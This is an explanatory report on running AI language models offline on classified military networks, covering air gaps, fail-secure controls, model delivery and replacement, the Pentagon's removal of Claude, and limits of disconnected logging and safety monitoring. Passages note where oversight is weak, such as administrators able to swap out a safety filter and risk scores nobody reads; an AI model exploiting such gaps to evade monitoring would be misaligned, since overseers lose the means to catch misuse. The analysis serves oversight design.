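# Fail-Secure AI in Classified Networks: Offline Models, Disconnected Logging and Kill Switches

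## Classified networks, offline models and the meaning of fail-secure

Armed forces and intelligence agencies keep their secrets on computer networks with no link to the public internet. Since 2024, some have also run large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, on these networks to sift classified reports and write code. A company that sells such a model to the public usually runs it on its own servers, where its staff can watch for misuse, release a correction within hours, or cut off a customer. They cannot do any of this from their own offices when the model runs on a classified network, and they may not learn what users ask it, how it answers, or whether it is running.

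Filters still crash and disks still fill up on such a network, and a model with access to other software may do something nobody asked for. Engineers call a system *fail-secure* when its protections stay in force through a failure, even if that means the service stops. Whether a military AI model should be fail-secure, and who should be able to switch it off, depends a good deal on how the networks work.

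### Enclaves, air gaps and the devices between them

The basic unit is the enclave, a set of computers that is under one security authority, separate from other networks and approved to hold information up to a stated level of secrecy. UNICOM Systems, a software vendor, defines the term in much the same way in its manual for NATO's architecture framework, the template the alliance's planners use to describe their systems. The computers can be in different buildings, since planners may group them by function. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes nearly the same idea under *security domain*, with one security policy and a single administrator. The single authority is the important part for an AI company, because that authority, not the company, decides what runs inside the enclave.

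An air gap is the absence of any network connection between a system and outside networks. Josefowitz (2022), in *Definition of "Air Gapped"*, a message to an industry mailing list on network security, reproduces strict draft definitions under which two systems are air-gapped only if no cable or radio link joins them and a person has to carry any data across by hand. A laptop in a safe would qualify, and so would a server room that receives files only on disks.

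Cloud companies use "air-gapped" more loosely. Breaking Defense (2025), a trade publication, describes an air-gapped cloud as one whose software and data all sit on a government intranet with no wired, wireless or other connection to the global internet. That cloud is still a network, possibly a large one with many users and machines, and there are no gaps between its own parts. The air gap prevents outsiders from reaching a model on the cloud and the model from reaching the outside, but it does not limit what the model can reach inside the cloud, which may include a great deal of classified material and any software that its operators have connected to it.

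Few classified networks are sealed completely, because information has to come in and sometimes has to go out. It usually crosses through a cross-domain solution, an approved device or set of devices that inspects data and passes it between networks with different levels of secrecy. NIST's *cross domain solution* entry defines it as a "controlled interface" that can work manually or automatically. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Fundamentals of Cross Domain Solutions* (2025) adds that it can provide controlled connectivity to networks that are otherwise isolated, "such as across an air gap". Under the strict definition of an air gap, a network with an automatic crossing no longer has one. In the United States, the National Security Agency (NSA) runs the office that oversees this technology across the government. NSA's *National Cross Domain Strategy & Management Office* page describes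 the office as the focal point for cross-domain needs.

A data diode is a simpler device, which NIST's *Data Diode* entry defines as one "that allows data to travel only in one direction". If the diode points into the enclave, operators can bring in software updates or a new model, but no data can leave through it, not even confirmation that the files arrived. If it points outward, operators can send out records of what a system did, and attackers cannot use the same line to send commands in. An outward diode does not check whether the records contain secrets, so a person or another system has to.

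### Impact Levels, and the trouble with Level 7

The US military sorts its cloud services by Impact Level, under rules set by the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA). DISA's *Cloud Service Provider (CSP) Security Requirements Guide (SRG)* (2025) assigns Level 2 to public and other low-sensitivity information, which users reach over the internet. Levels 4 and 5 are for sensitive but unclassified information. Level 6 is for classified information up to Secret, the grade below Top Secret.

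Level 6 is a good example of what "air-gapped cloud" usually means. Users connect through private links to SIPRNet, the Pentagon's Secret-level network, or through other approved circuits. The provider must dedicate all of the infrastructure to government use and keep it separate from its other systems. But DISA expects the service to be an exact or close copy of the provider's commercial product, which helps explain how a commercial AI service can move onto a secret network with relatively few changes.

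Level 7 is harder to pin down. DISA's public guide, in its edition of 30 January 2025, has no such level. It leaves missions above Secret to other policies, and so does the companion volume for the military's own programme managers, DISA's *Cloud Computing Mission Owner Security Requirements Guide* (2025). Journalists have filled the space in different ways:

- Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026) has Level 7 supporting "highly restricted data".
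- Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) calls it "a semi-official term for the most highly classified systems".
- Martin (2026), in *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic*, a report for the German broadcaster DW, puts both Level 6 and Level 7 at Secret and below.

Martin's version is probably a mistake, since it would leave Level 7 with nothing to add to Level 6. The safest reading is that Level 7 covers information too sensitive for Level 6. Public guides describe what a Level 6 cloud must do when a component fails, but they give no such requirements for Level 7.

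### Weights, inference and telemetry

A trained language model is stored as a very large collection of numbers, called weights, which hold what the model learned in training. Anyone who has the weights, a program to run them and suitable chips can use the model without its maker's help. This makes offline use possible, but it also greatly weakens the maker's control once the model is delivered.

Inference means running the finished model to produce answers. The software turns a user's question into numbers, combines them with the weights and produces a reply a small piece of text at a time. The weights stay the same throughout, so a model can read a secret file to answer a question about it and the next user still gets the same model as before. The file's text may survive in a saved conversation or a log, however. Training is a separate, far more expensive process that changes the weights.

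Telemetry is the set of records a running system produces about its health, use and behaviour, such as how many requests it handled, which ones a filter blocked, which tools the model called and when a machine ran out of memory. On a commercial service these records normally go to the company as they are produced, but in an enclave they stay inside. Such *detached telemetry* may be complete, but the people best able to interpret it may never see it.

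### What a door lock does in a power cut

Three terms describe how a system behaves when part of it breaks. A fail-secure system, also called fail-closed, keeps its protections in force even if the service stops. A fail-safe system ends up in the state least likely to harm people or property. A fail-operational system keeps working.

"Fail-secure" and "fail-safe" call for opposite behaviour in an electric door lock when the power fails, though the terms sound almost synonymous. A fail-secure lock stays locked, so a thief gains nothing by cutting the power. A fail-safe lock releases, so that people inside can escape if the building is on fire. A fail-operational lock switches to a battery and keeps reading cards until the battery runs out. A fail-secure lock harms nobody on a vault, but on a crowded office it could kill everyone inside in a fire, even while working as designed.

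Builders often avoid the conflict with a door that stays locked from the street but opens by a handle from the inside. This works because the thief and the office workers are on different sides of the door. Separating them is harder with an AI model, because a legitimate officer and an intruder with a stolen password type into the same input box.

The official US wording is in NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), a catalogue of security requirements known as SP 800-53. DISA's cloud rules build on it, and two of its entries are relevant here.

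Control SC-7(18), "Fail Secure", covers boundary protection devices, which guard the edge of a network. If one fails, the organisation must still "prevent systems from entering unsecure states", which NIST explains as states "where intended security properties no longer hold". NIST gives routers, firewalls and application gateways as examples of the interfaces covered. A failure must not let outside information into the device or cause an unauthorised release. A crashed firewall therefore complies if it blocks all traffic, even though users lose their connection, but not if it lets all traffic through.

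Control SC-24, "Fail in Known State", leaves the organisation to specify which failures it is planning for, on which components, what state the system should fail into and what information about its condition it should preserve as it fails. NIST gives both security and physical reasons for choosing the state in advance. A known state helps to protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information, and a known *safe* state helps to avoid injury to people or destruction of property. NIST's *Fail to Known State* entry has almost the same sentence about injury. It comes from guidance for manufacturing, where there is good reason to put physical safety ahead of data.

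The catalogue therefore specifies how the boundary must fail but leaves the organisation to decide for everything behind it. Neither control mentions AI models or requires a particular design for a safety classifier, a separate model that scores prompts or answers for misuse or danger. If an engineer builds the classifier as a gateway through which every prompt must pass, SC-7(18) gives a reasonable argument that the main model should stop answering whenever the classifier stops working. If the classifier runs alongside the main model and only raises flags, that argument is much weaker, and SC-24 would let the organisation choose "keep answering" as its known state.

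These texts are current. NIST (2025) issued Release 5.2.0 of the catalogue on 27 August 2025, mainly to make software updates and patches more secure and reliable, and its list of changes includes neither control. FedRAMP, the programme that approves cloud services for US agencies, has a *System and Communications Protection* page, last modified on 11 May 2026, that is still based on Release 5.2.0.

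Like SC-7(18), DISA's cloud guide puts confidentiality ahead of availability, though less explicitly. DISA sets the confidentiality and integrity requirements for Level 6 at high. For availability, it checks only the FedRAMP baseline, and a military customer who needs more has to write it into the contract.

### How common these deployments are

An early landmark was Microsoft's deployment of a model based on OpenAI's GPT-4 on an isolated cloud for US intelligence agencies, which Manson (2024) reported in *Microsoft reveals AI that lives away from the internet for spies*. A Microsoft executive called it the first major large language model to run fully separated from the internet. The work took 18 months and included overhauling an existing AI supercomputer in Iowa. About 10,000 people could in theory access the model.

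William Chappell, who led the project, told Manson that "isolated" meant off the internet but on a special network open only to the US government. The model was therefore air-gapped in the sense cloud companies use, rather than confined to a laptop in a safe. Chappell also described the model as static, meaning it could read files but not learn from them, so secrets in one user's questions could not enter the model and appear in another user's answers. The service went live in early May 2024, before the intelligence agencies had tested and accredited it.

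Anthropic, the maker of Claude, was the first AI company to deploy its models on the Pentagon's own classified systems, according to Federal News Network. Claude ran there as part of Maven, a set of military tools from the software company Palantir. A dispute over how the military may use Claude later led to lawsuits.

The largest step came on 1 May 2026, when the Department of War (as the Department of Defense has called itself since September 2025) announced agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Under the agreements, described in *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, the companies are to deploy their technology at Impact Levels 6 and 7 for "lawful operational use". SpaceX is on the list because it now includes the AI company xAI.

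Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, told CNBC that the eight companies include open-source developers, makers of proprietary models and infrastructure companies such as Microsoft and Amazon, Breaking Defense reported, so there are not necessarily eight models. Where a company supplies only the data centre, or anyone can already download the weights, it is not obvious which developer could keep some control over the model, or how.

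When the agreements were announced, some companies had contracts and others were still settling details, and the Pentagon gave no date for the models' arrival. The department reported that more than 1.3 million of its personnel had used GenAI.mil, its official AI platform, in five months. But according to Federal News Network, the platform started with Google's Gemini for sensitive, unclassified data, with Levels 6 and 7 still to come, so the figure reflects demand for AI tools more than classified use. Two months later, *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026), from Senator Warren's office, objected that Congress and the public still knew little about what the tools were for.

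The practice extends beyond the United States. On 24 November 2025 Google Cloud (2025) announced a multi-million-dollar contract with NATO's communications agency for the air-gapped version of its Distributed Cloud, which includes Gemini, according to Breaking Defense. The Joint Analysis, Training and Education Centre in Bydgoszcz, Poland, where NATO and Ukraine study the lessons of Russia's war, will use the system for classified work. Google had signed a similar deal with the British Ministry of Defence some months before, according to Computer Weekly's *Google wins multimillion-pound contract to supply sovereign cloud services to Nato*. The same product also has DISA's approval for Level 6, according to Google Cloud's *DoD compliance scope for Distributed Cloud air-gapped* page, so knowing how it behaves in a failure would matter to users in both the United States and Europe.

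All of this comes from announcements and press reports, which are better evidence of government purchases than of what governments run. It is enough to conclude that offline models have gone from a single experiment in 2024 to ordinary procurement in 2026.

### Where the last line of safety should lie

There are three competing positions on what the last line of defence should be. The first is that the military alone should hold the off switch because it answers for the mission, and that no company should be able to limit or stop the model after delivery. The second is that the developer should keep some limits in force after the handover, because it knows best how the model can go wrong. It could do this through its contract, the safeguards it ships with the model or its own security-cleared staff. The third is that the last line of defence should be mechanisms outside the model, such as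 network boundaries that close when they fail and kill switches built into the hardware, so that it does not rely on either party's judgement in the moment.

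## How a model is delivered, run and replaced without a connection

Who handles the model at each stage partly determines whether the military, the developer or some outside mechanism can act as the last line of defence. Usually four parties are involved: the developer trains the model, a cloud host runs the computers, an integrator builds the software that connects the model to users and documents, and the military approves the result and uses it. For Claude on the Pentagon's classified networks, the developer was Anthropic, the host was Amazon Web Services and the integrator was Palantir, under a 2024 deal that *These startups are racing to make AI safe* (German, 2026) credits with making the deployment possible.

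The developer's role ends once it has delivered the model. When Anthropic sued over the Pentagon's ban on its products, it gave evidence that it only hands the model to the Pentagon or a prime contractor, and afterwards cannot access, alter or shut it down, or see what users type. The government did not dispute this, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The evidence is Anthropic's own, but the government had good reason to rebut it if it could, because it had justified the ban partly by the danger of a backdoor.

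### Approval

Each new version of Claude went through security tests and separate evaluations by the cloud hosts and the military before anyone could use it operationally. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the evaluators gave the model prompts resembling real work and compared its answers with those of baseline models and people. Such tests can cover only a sample of a model's behavior. Anthropic neither ran nor supervised this testing, and only responded to the department's feedback and requests.

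Both the company and its model need approval. Anthropic went through 18 months of vetting before it was cleared to support Top Secret projects. Approval for one environment does not carry over to another. Claude was on classified systems by late 2024 but was not authorised for unclassified work at Impact Levels 4 and 5 until June 2025.

Newer suppliers told Reuters that the military now brings them onto secret and top-secret networks in less than three months, down from 18 months or longer (*Pentagon reaches agreements with top AI companies, but not Anthropic*, 2026). It is not clear from their account whether the military does the same checks faster or does fewer of them.

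### Moving 400 gigabytes across an air gap

Take a model with 400 billion parameters, another name for its weights, each stored in 8 bits. Eight bits make one byte, so the weights fill 400 gigabytes (GB). Over a link that carries 1 gigabit per second, with 80% of that usable, the transfer takes:

400 GB × 8 = 3,200 gigabits

3,200 ÷ 0.8 gigabits per second = 4,000 seconds, or about 67 minutes

At 16 bits per weight, the file size and transfer time both double. With a data diode, the receiving computer cannot request missing data, so the sender has to either include spare data for repairing gaps or send everything twice, which takes about 2 hours and 13 minutes. A portable drive that reads 1 GB per second can copy the weights in under 7 minutes at each end, but someone then has to scan it, sign for it and carry it in. None of this takes long compared with three months of approval, so the size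 of the model is not much of an obstacle.

Google Cloud's *About Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped* describes how customers download the software on a machine with internet access, move it on an external or thumb drive, and upload it to their own hardware. They also have to bring a copy of the manuals, since nobody inside the air-gapped environment can look anything up online. Model weights can be moved the same way.

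GSE, a technology vendor, recommends using three separate machines for this kind of transfer. One downloads the files, another verifies them, and the third stores and distributes them inside the closed network. This avoids connecting one computer first to a supplier's website and then to the closed network, which would form a temporary bridge between them. The advice comes from a company blog about firmware and other updates and is not evidence of military practice, but the same reasoning applies to a model.

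Two checks then confirm that the right files have arrived. The first uses a *hash*, a short number that a program calculates from a file and that changes completely if even one bit of the file does. The developer publishes the hash, the receiving team calculates it again, and a mismatch means the copy is damaged or altered. Large models usually come as dozens of files with a manifest listing each file's hash, so the team can replace one bad file without moving all 400 GB again.

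Google's instructions allow either a SHA256 hash or the older MD5. MD5 will catch an accidental error but is a poor defence against sabotage, because someone who prepares two different files can give them the same MD5 value.

Even a good hash does not establish who made the file, since an attacker who replaces the weights can replace the published hash too. A *digital signature* deals with this. The developer signs the manifest with a private key, and the team inside checks the signature with a matching public key that it obtained earlier by a trusted route. A valid signature means that these are the files the developer signed. It is no evidence that the model behaves well, and an ordinary virus scanner cannot help there either, because it looks for harmful program code and the weights are just numbers. (Some older file formats for weights can carry code that runs on opening, which is a good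 reason to refuse them.)

### Loading the model and finding documents for it

The host next copies the weights from disk into the memory of its accelerators, the chips that do most of the arithmetic, and starts the program that serves answers. That program and its supporting parts normally come from public collections on the internet, but inside an enclave they have to come from a local one. D2iQ's *Upgrade*, a manual for software that manages groups of servers, requires offline customers to have a local registry containing every installation image, or packaged program, that the system will need. If an image is missing, the installation stops until somebody brings it in.

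The registry also gives its administrators considerable power. Under a Google Cloud procedure, an operator with full administrator rights can upload a modified system image to an air-gapped installation, for instance to repair a fault. Someone with the same rights could probably replace a safety filter if the developer supplied it as a separate program. A safeguard trained into the weights is harder to remove, though anyone who holds the weights can retrain them.

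Users log in through a directory inside the enclave, which also records what each user may read. These permissions matter most when the model works with documents. Integrators generally leave the model's weights unchanged and use *retrieval-augmented generation*, in which software finds relevant passages and adds them to the user's question.

German illustrates this with an analyst who covers Iraq and wants a count of US warships in the Persian Gulf. The software has already indexed a library of reports by meaning, giving passages about similar things similar lists of numbers. It searches only the library the analyst is cleared to read and passes the closest matches to the model. If the same analyst asks for the names of informants in China, the search finds nothing, because that library has no reports on China. The software has to check access before passing any text to the model, since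 a model cannot be relied on to withhold something already in its prompt.

Several smaller companies supply parts of this system. Unstructured converts messy files into searchable text, Arize AI monitors the pipeline for errors, and Ask Sage sells the interface where users type. Such systems often delete the questions and answers when a session ends, which protects secrets but removes evidence of misuse.

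### Why fixed hardware limits the number of users

Retrieved documents take up memory. A model processes text in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and for each token in a conversation it stores two sets of numbers, called keys and values, in every layer of its network. This saves it from processing the whole conversation again for each new word. The memory for one token is:

2 × layers × key-value heads × head dimension × bytes per number

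The 2 is for the keys and the values. The heads are parallel sets of keys and values within a layer, and the head dimension is how many numbers each key or value has. A model with 80 layers, 8 key-value heads, a head dimension of 128 and 2 bytes per number needs 327,680 bytes per token, or about 0.33 MB. A conversation of 32,768 tokens, roughly 25,000 English words, needs nearly 11 GB on top of the weights.

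Suppose the host has one server with eight 80 GB accelerators, or 640 GB in total. The weights take 400 GB, and a reasonable allowance for other working memory is 40 GB. That leaves 200 GB, enough for 18 full-length conversations at once. A nineteenth user has to wait, or the software has to cut someone's conversation short. If every conversation stays within 4,096 tokens, the same server can hold 149 at once, although answers may become slow before then.

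When demand surges, an enclave has only the machines in its building, whereas a commercial service would move work to idle machines elsewhere. Shirodkar (2025), announcing that Google would offer its Gemini models on the platform, described installations from a single server to hundreds of racks, so a site can have a lot of capacity. But Google Cloud expands an air-gapped site by adding physical racks and hardware blocks, which have to be ordered, delivered and installed.

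Operators can also compress the model. At 4 bits per weight, the example model shrinks to 200 GB, and the server can hold 37 full-length conversations instead of 18. But compression can change a model's answers, so the military would need to test the compressed version rather than rely on results from the original.

A local safety classifier needs little memory by comparison. One with 8 billion parameters at 8 bits each needs 8 GB for its weights, less than a single long conversation uses. Lack of memory alone would be a weak reason for an operator to leave it out.

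### What replaces the missing connection

Much of an ordinary AI service depends on the internet in ways its users never notice. Each dependency needs a local substitute.

| What the service needs | With a connection | Inside an enclave |
|---|---|---|
| List of cancelled certificates | Servers fetch it from the issuer | Administrators import a copy regularly |
| Correct time | Servers ask a public time service | A local time server, perhaps with a satellite receiver or its own precise clock |
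| Software packages | Servers download them from public collections | A local registry that staff fill by drive or one-way link |
| Licence check | The program contacts the seller | A signed licence file with an end date |
| Safety classifier | The developer screens prompts on its own servers | A local classifier, a local recorder of risk scores, or nothing |
| Extra capacity | The host borrows idle machines | Queues, shorter conversations or new hardware |

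Certificates are digital credentials that let machines and users prove who they are. If someone steals one, the issuer adds it to a revocation list, but a server with last month's list will still accept a certificate that the issuer cancelled yesterday. The lists also expire. If administrators forget to import a new one, the software can either reject every certificate, which is fail-secure but may lock everyone out of the model, or continue using the old list, which keeps the model available to its users but may also let the thief in.

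A server uses its clock to check whether certificates and licences have expired. If the clock runs far ahead, the server may reject ones that are still valid. If an administrator sets the clock back, an expired licence may work again, so a licence is a weak control over anyone who can change the clock.

The safety classifier is the dependency that changes most. Anthropic's safeguards on the commercial version of Claude can detect harmful activity as it happens and sometimes intervene. The national security version, Claude Gov, has only a limited monitor that records a risk score for each prompt, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Anthropic cannot see the scores, and the monitor cannot affect the model. Claude Gov should therefore keep answering if the monitor crashes, and it will answer even a prompt with a very high risk score unless the model itself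 refuses.

### A cloud that two people can carry

The same substitutions have to fit into one box when troops take a model into the field. Google's air-gapped appliance weighs about 100 pounds, has wheels and handles, and holds three servers and a network switch. Google designed it for places such as tents and repurposed buildings, which are dustier and hotter than a data centre. It does not run while people are moving it.

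The appliance has its own login system, so users can sign in without an outside directory, but the customer has to provide a time server on the local network. The disks are encrypted, and Google separately ships the hardware keys that unlock them, so someone who steals the appliance in transit should not be able to read the disks. The appliance has limited spare capacity if a part fails. Its audit log reaches the main data centre only when someone copies it over by hand.

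The division of labour also differs here. Google or a contractor installs the system, and the customer then configures, monitors and updates it. Google Cloud's *Update and patch device* instructs the customer to download the update files from Google's online storage and install them from a laptop. Google's staff wipe the machine when it is returned. Until then, the military unit is both host and user, and the quality of the maintenance depends on whoever in the unit has the training.

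The US Air Force took the appliance to Guam in July 2025 for Mobility Guardian, a large exercise with allied forces. *Google Distributed Cloud at the edge powers U.S. Air Force Mobility Guardian* (Najmi and Kobuke, 2025) describes how it was used there without a connection. Airmen used Google's generative models to transcribe speech, read text from images, translate and summarise. They also loaded hundreds of pages of maintenance manuals so that a mechanic could ask about a fault and get an answer based on the manuals. Software from General Dynamics Information Technology, the integrator, processed air defence data to track flight paths. When the connection returned, the appliance synchronised its data with the main network.

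Najmi and Kobuke work for Google, and they give no figures for accuracy, speed or breakdowns. The classification level of the work is also unclear. They describe the appliance as suitable for information up to Secret, but Google Cloud lists accreditation only at the unclassified Level 5, and the messaging platform in Guam ran at Level 2. The exercise is fair evidence that AI tools can do useful work on an appliance with no connection, but weak evidence about large models on secret data, especially since the AI services Google lists for the appliance are mainly translation, speech recognition and text recognition, which need far less memory than a 400 GB model.

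### Replacing a model, and going back

Anthropic cannot repair Claude with a small patch, as developers often can with ordinary software. It has to train a new model, which completely replaces the old one. In an enclave, this means repeating most of the sequence, with another 400 GB to transfer, check, test and load.

The swap itself can take minutes, according to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, which cites a source close to Palantir who said it is simple to take out one model and install another. That is plausible, since a disk that reads 2 GB per second loads 400 GB in a little over 3 minutes. But the 640 GB server in the example cannot hold the old and new models at once, so its operator needs either a second server or a short outage.

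A careful operator keeps the old weights on disk in case the new model performs badly. Returning to the old model, called *rollback*, also requires its serving software, instructions and settings, because integrators adjust these for each model. Google Cloud includes automated rollback in its tools for upgrading groups of servers. This can restore the programs around a model, but people still have to decide whether the new model's answers are worse. Rollback also restores any dangerous flaw that led the military to replace the old model.

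### Removing Claude from the Pentagon

The Pentagon's removal of Claude is the best public record of how long it takes to replace a model that people depend on. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced the ban on 27 February 2026, after Anthropic refused to drop two limits on military use, and allowed six months for the change. Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, then sent a memo ordering its components to remove all Anthropic products within 180 days. The district court dates the memo 5 March, while CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology* dates it 6 March. The order covered systems for nuclear weapons, missile defence and cyber warfare. Only Davies could grant an exemption, for critical work with no workable alternative.

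The Pentagon was slow to start replacing Claude. On 17 March its chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said it would take more than a month even to begin moving operations in Iran off Claude, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). Three days later a Marine Corps colonel said the Corps would not use Claude in Maven, according to Rozouvan and Barton's *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs*. In June the Pentagon was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements on classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026).

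The deadline moved twice in the meantime, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026). Hegseth's announcement set it at 27 August, and the March memo moved it to 2 September. Davies then issued a nearly identical memo on 2 April, which restarted the 180 days and moved the deadline to 29 September. The Air Force did not issue its own order until 21 May. Its research laboratory wrote to contractors on 9 July, asking them to report any use of Anthropic's products by 1 August and remove them by 1 September.

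On 10 September the Pentagon's Emil Michael told reporters that about 90% of the move was complete. According to Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, the work on Maven and other Palantir systems had moved "months ago", and the rest would follow by the end of the month. Michael did not say whether the 90% referred to systems, users or tasks. His statement came 188 days after 6 March, so the department had missed its original deadline, and perhaps a tenth of the work remained.

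The courts did not stop the process. Anthropic won in the district court on 27 August, but a federal appeals court upheld the blacklisting on 25 September, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). On 5 October the BBC reported that the Pentagon had stopped using Claude, according to *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), an article on the South Korean news site iNews24. The BBC's report came seven months after the first memo, although the same change takes minutes on a single server.

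Most of that time went into work other than changing the model itself. Contractors first had to find Claude, which was hard because software companies build on each other's products and a customer may not know which model a program uses. Integrators then had to disconnect it from one application after another, and each replacement needed security approval. Users also had to adjust. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official who studies how people rely on machines, told Scientific American that staff had learned Claude's weaknesses and would keep checking for those while the new model made different mistakes.

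Opinions differ on how well the replacements perform. Michael told reporters that Maven users much preferred newer versions of ChatGPT and found xAI's Grok faster. Pentagon staff and contractors had told Reuters in the spring that they thought Claude was superior and were reluctant to give it up. Michael had an interest in the move going well, and the staff were comparing a tool they knew with ones they had barely used.

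Seven months would be far too long to remove a model with a dangerous fault. Operators could switch it off much sooner, but the people who relied on it would then have to work without it. Michael called the department's dependence on a single model a mistake, and his remedy is to keep several suppliers. A spare needs little extra hardware, since a second approved model can be stored on disk and uses no accelerator memory until someone loads it. Testing every new version of both models, and making sure that each application works with either one, costs more.

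## What disconnected logging keeps and what it loses

Someone has to notice that a model is faulty before anyone can switch it off or replace it. When the telemetry is disconnected, detection depends on who inside the enclave reads the records and how soon they read them.

An AI service produces four main kinds of record. A security audit trail shows who did what on the computers, and health readings show whether the machines are working. The service can also save the prompts and answers, and the scores a safety classifier gives them. Having no outside reader in real time matters little for the audit trail but a great deal for the prompts and answers.

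### The security audit trail

Governments regulate the audit trail more closely than the other records. In the United States, classified networks are *national security systems*, and an interagency body, the Committee on National Security Systems, sets the rules for them. The March 2014 edition of the committee's *CNSSI No. 1253* lists fifteen kinds of event that such a system should be able to record, including logging on, opening or deleting a file, using administrator rights, printing, copying data to or from a disk, and reading the logs. Staff had to review and back up the records at least once a week. Where a system needed a warning that its log storage was filling up, the warning had to come by the time the storage was 75% full.

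Suppose an officer asks a model to summarise a folder of reports and then prints the summary. The audit trail will show the logon, the files and the printing, each with a time, but not what the officer asked or whether the summary was right. If the model opened the files under its own account, the trail may not link the files to the officer unless the integrator built the system to pass the user's identity with each request.

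Local administrators and security officers can read this trail, and so can government inspectors with the right clearance. Keeping the developer out does little harm here, because an AI company has no special skill in spotting a stolen password and armed forces have their own security centres for that.

The 2014 rules required agencies to keep audit records for five years if they concerned intelligence sources and methods or other compartmented information (secrets restricted to people on a specific access list), and for one year otherwise. The Committee on National Security Systems' *Categorization and Control Selection for National Security Systems* (2022) replaced that edition, so those figures may have changed. DISA's *Application Security and Development Security Technical Implementation Guide* (2025) requires 30 months of retention for military applications, the first 12 in active storage,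 and five years for records about sources and methods.

Civilian agencies have shorter minimums. *Ensuring Effective and Efficient Agency Logging and Network Visibility* (Vought, 2026), a White House budget office memo that exempts national security systems, requires agencies to keep logs searchable for six months and retrievable for a year. After a suspected break-in, civilian agencies must also give their logs to the FBI and the government's cybersecurity agency on request.

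Some evidence disappears much sooner. A *packet capture* is a full copy of the data crossing a network. Under the National Archives' *General Records Schedule 3.2*, agencies are to destroy it when it is 72 hours old, unless they have a reason to keep it longer. Agencies may apply that schedule to national security systems. An investigator who hears of a problem after three weeks could then see that a connection took place, but not what data crossed it.

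The rules are also changing. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026), dated 12 June, made NIST's standards the minimum for national security systems unless the committee decides otherwise. It gave the committee 90 days to review all its instructions and another 90 to withdraw or align those that needed it.

### Machine health

Health readings include temperature, memory use, queue length, response times and crashes. The host's engineers can usually act on them without outside help, because problems such as running out of memory look much the same in an enclave as anywhere else.

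The engineers have few machines to compare. A company that monitors thousands of servers might notice that one batch of accelerators has started making arithmetic errors, but the staff of an enclave with eight accelerators would see an occasional odd answer and could easily blame the model.

Many of these readings look harmless enough to send out, but some are not. Requests per hour rise when a headquarters gets busy, so an adversary who saw the count could infer that an operation is coming. When a program crashes, it often saves a copy of its memory, which may include what users were asking at that moment. Security officers have the most reason to withhold this crash file, even though it is probably what developers would most like to have.

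### Prompts and answers

Developers need a model's conversations to learn how it behaves, but these are the hardest records to share. Some systems delete them at the end of each session. If an enclave keeps them, the records can be complete, but few people are allowed to read them.

Secrecy attaches to information, whatever file holds it. Under US rules on *derivative classification*, anyone who copies, paraphrases or summarises classified information must give the new document the same protection as the original. A prompt that quotes a Secret report is therefore Secret, as are the log entry that stores the prompt and the backup of the log. A question that quotes nothing can still be secret if it reveals whom an agency is interested in. Log entries that are harmless individually can also become classified as a collection if they show a pattern.

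A complete log also creates a problem inside the enclave. The software that finds documents for the model searches only the libraries each analyst is cleared to read, but a log of everyone's prompts brings passages from all of those libraries together in one place. The operator must either limit access to very few people or divide the log along the same lines as the libraries, in which case nobody sees the whole log. The Committee on National Security Systems warns that personal information "resident in audit logs" creates a separate privacy risk.

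A declassified summary can describe a model's error to people outside the network, but it leaves out the sensitive details. Suppose an analyst gives the model three reports on shipping and asks which port a certain vessel visited on 3 May, and the model names a port that appears in none of them. A reviewer preparing the summary for release would remove the vessel, the port, the date and anything that pointed to the source, leaving something like "the model gave a location that the documents did not support".

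The developer already knew that models sometimes make this mistake. It would want to know whether the reports contradicted each other, whether the vessel's name resembled the port's, or whether the mistake happens only when the prompt is very long. The summary omits these details, so the developer cannot reproduce the error from it.

A better method is to rebuild the failure with invented ships and ports, check inside the enclave that the model still makes the same mistake, and send out the invented version. This takes someone with a clearance who understands the model well, such as a cleared member of the developer's staff. The method fails whenever the mistake depended on the real names.

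### The scores that Anthropic cannot read

A classifier's scores contain far less secret material than the conversations do, so they seem the natural thing to share with a developer. A score might be a single number between 0 and 1, and a local reviewer can use the scores to sort a day's prompts and read the most worrying first.

Claude Gov's monitor is the best-documented case, and the developer does not receive its scores. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, in its order of 27 August 2026, treated it as undisputed that the developer does not get the scores and that the monitor cannot intervene. It is not clear who in the Department of War reads the scores, if anyone does.

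Anthropic's contract terms for the department barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the company had no technical way to enforce these terms. It also had no records of its own on the department's use, so it could not have found a breach that way.

Anthropic had to rely on conversation instead, with poor results. The Pentagon's Emil Michael complained that Anthropic had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation, and later explained that he meant a remark by an Anthropic executive to a software vendor. The court record does not establish whether the executive was worried about Claude's ability, the law or something else. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had already told the department that the company had no objection. Shared scores would not have settled what the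 remark meant, but a company that regularly received some information about use would have less need to ask others about it.

Scores would still be hard to interpret without the prompts. Intelligence analysts routinely write about weapons, terrorism and hacking, so a classifier trained on public traffic would probably give high scores to a lot of legitimate work. Unless somebody read the prompts, a developer that saw the average score rise could not tell whether misuse had increased or a new team of weapons analysts had started using the model.

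### A log that shows tampering

A log that stays inside the enclave is only as trustworthy as the people who can edit it. The Committee on National Security Systems assumes in its requirements that insider threats exist in the organisations it covers and that sophisticated attackers may already be inside their systems. An administrator who misused a model would also be well placed to delete the evidence.

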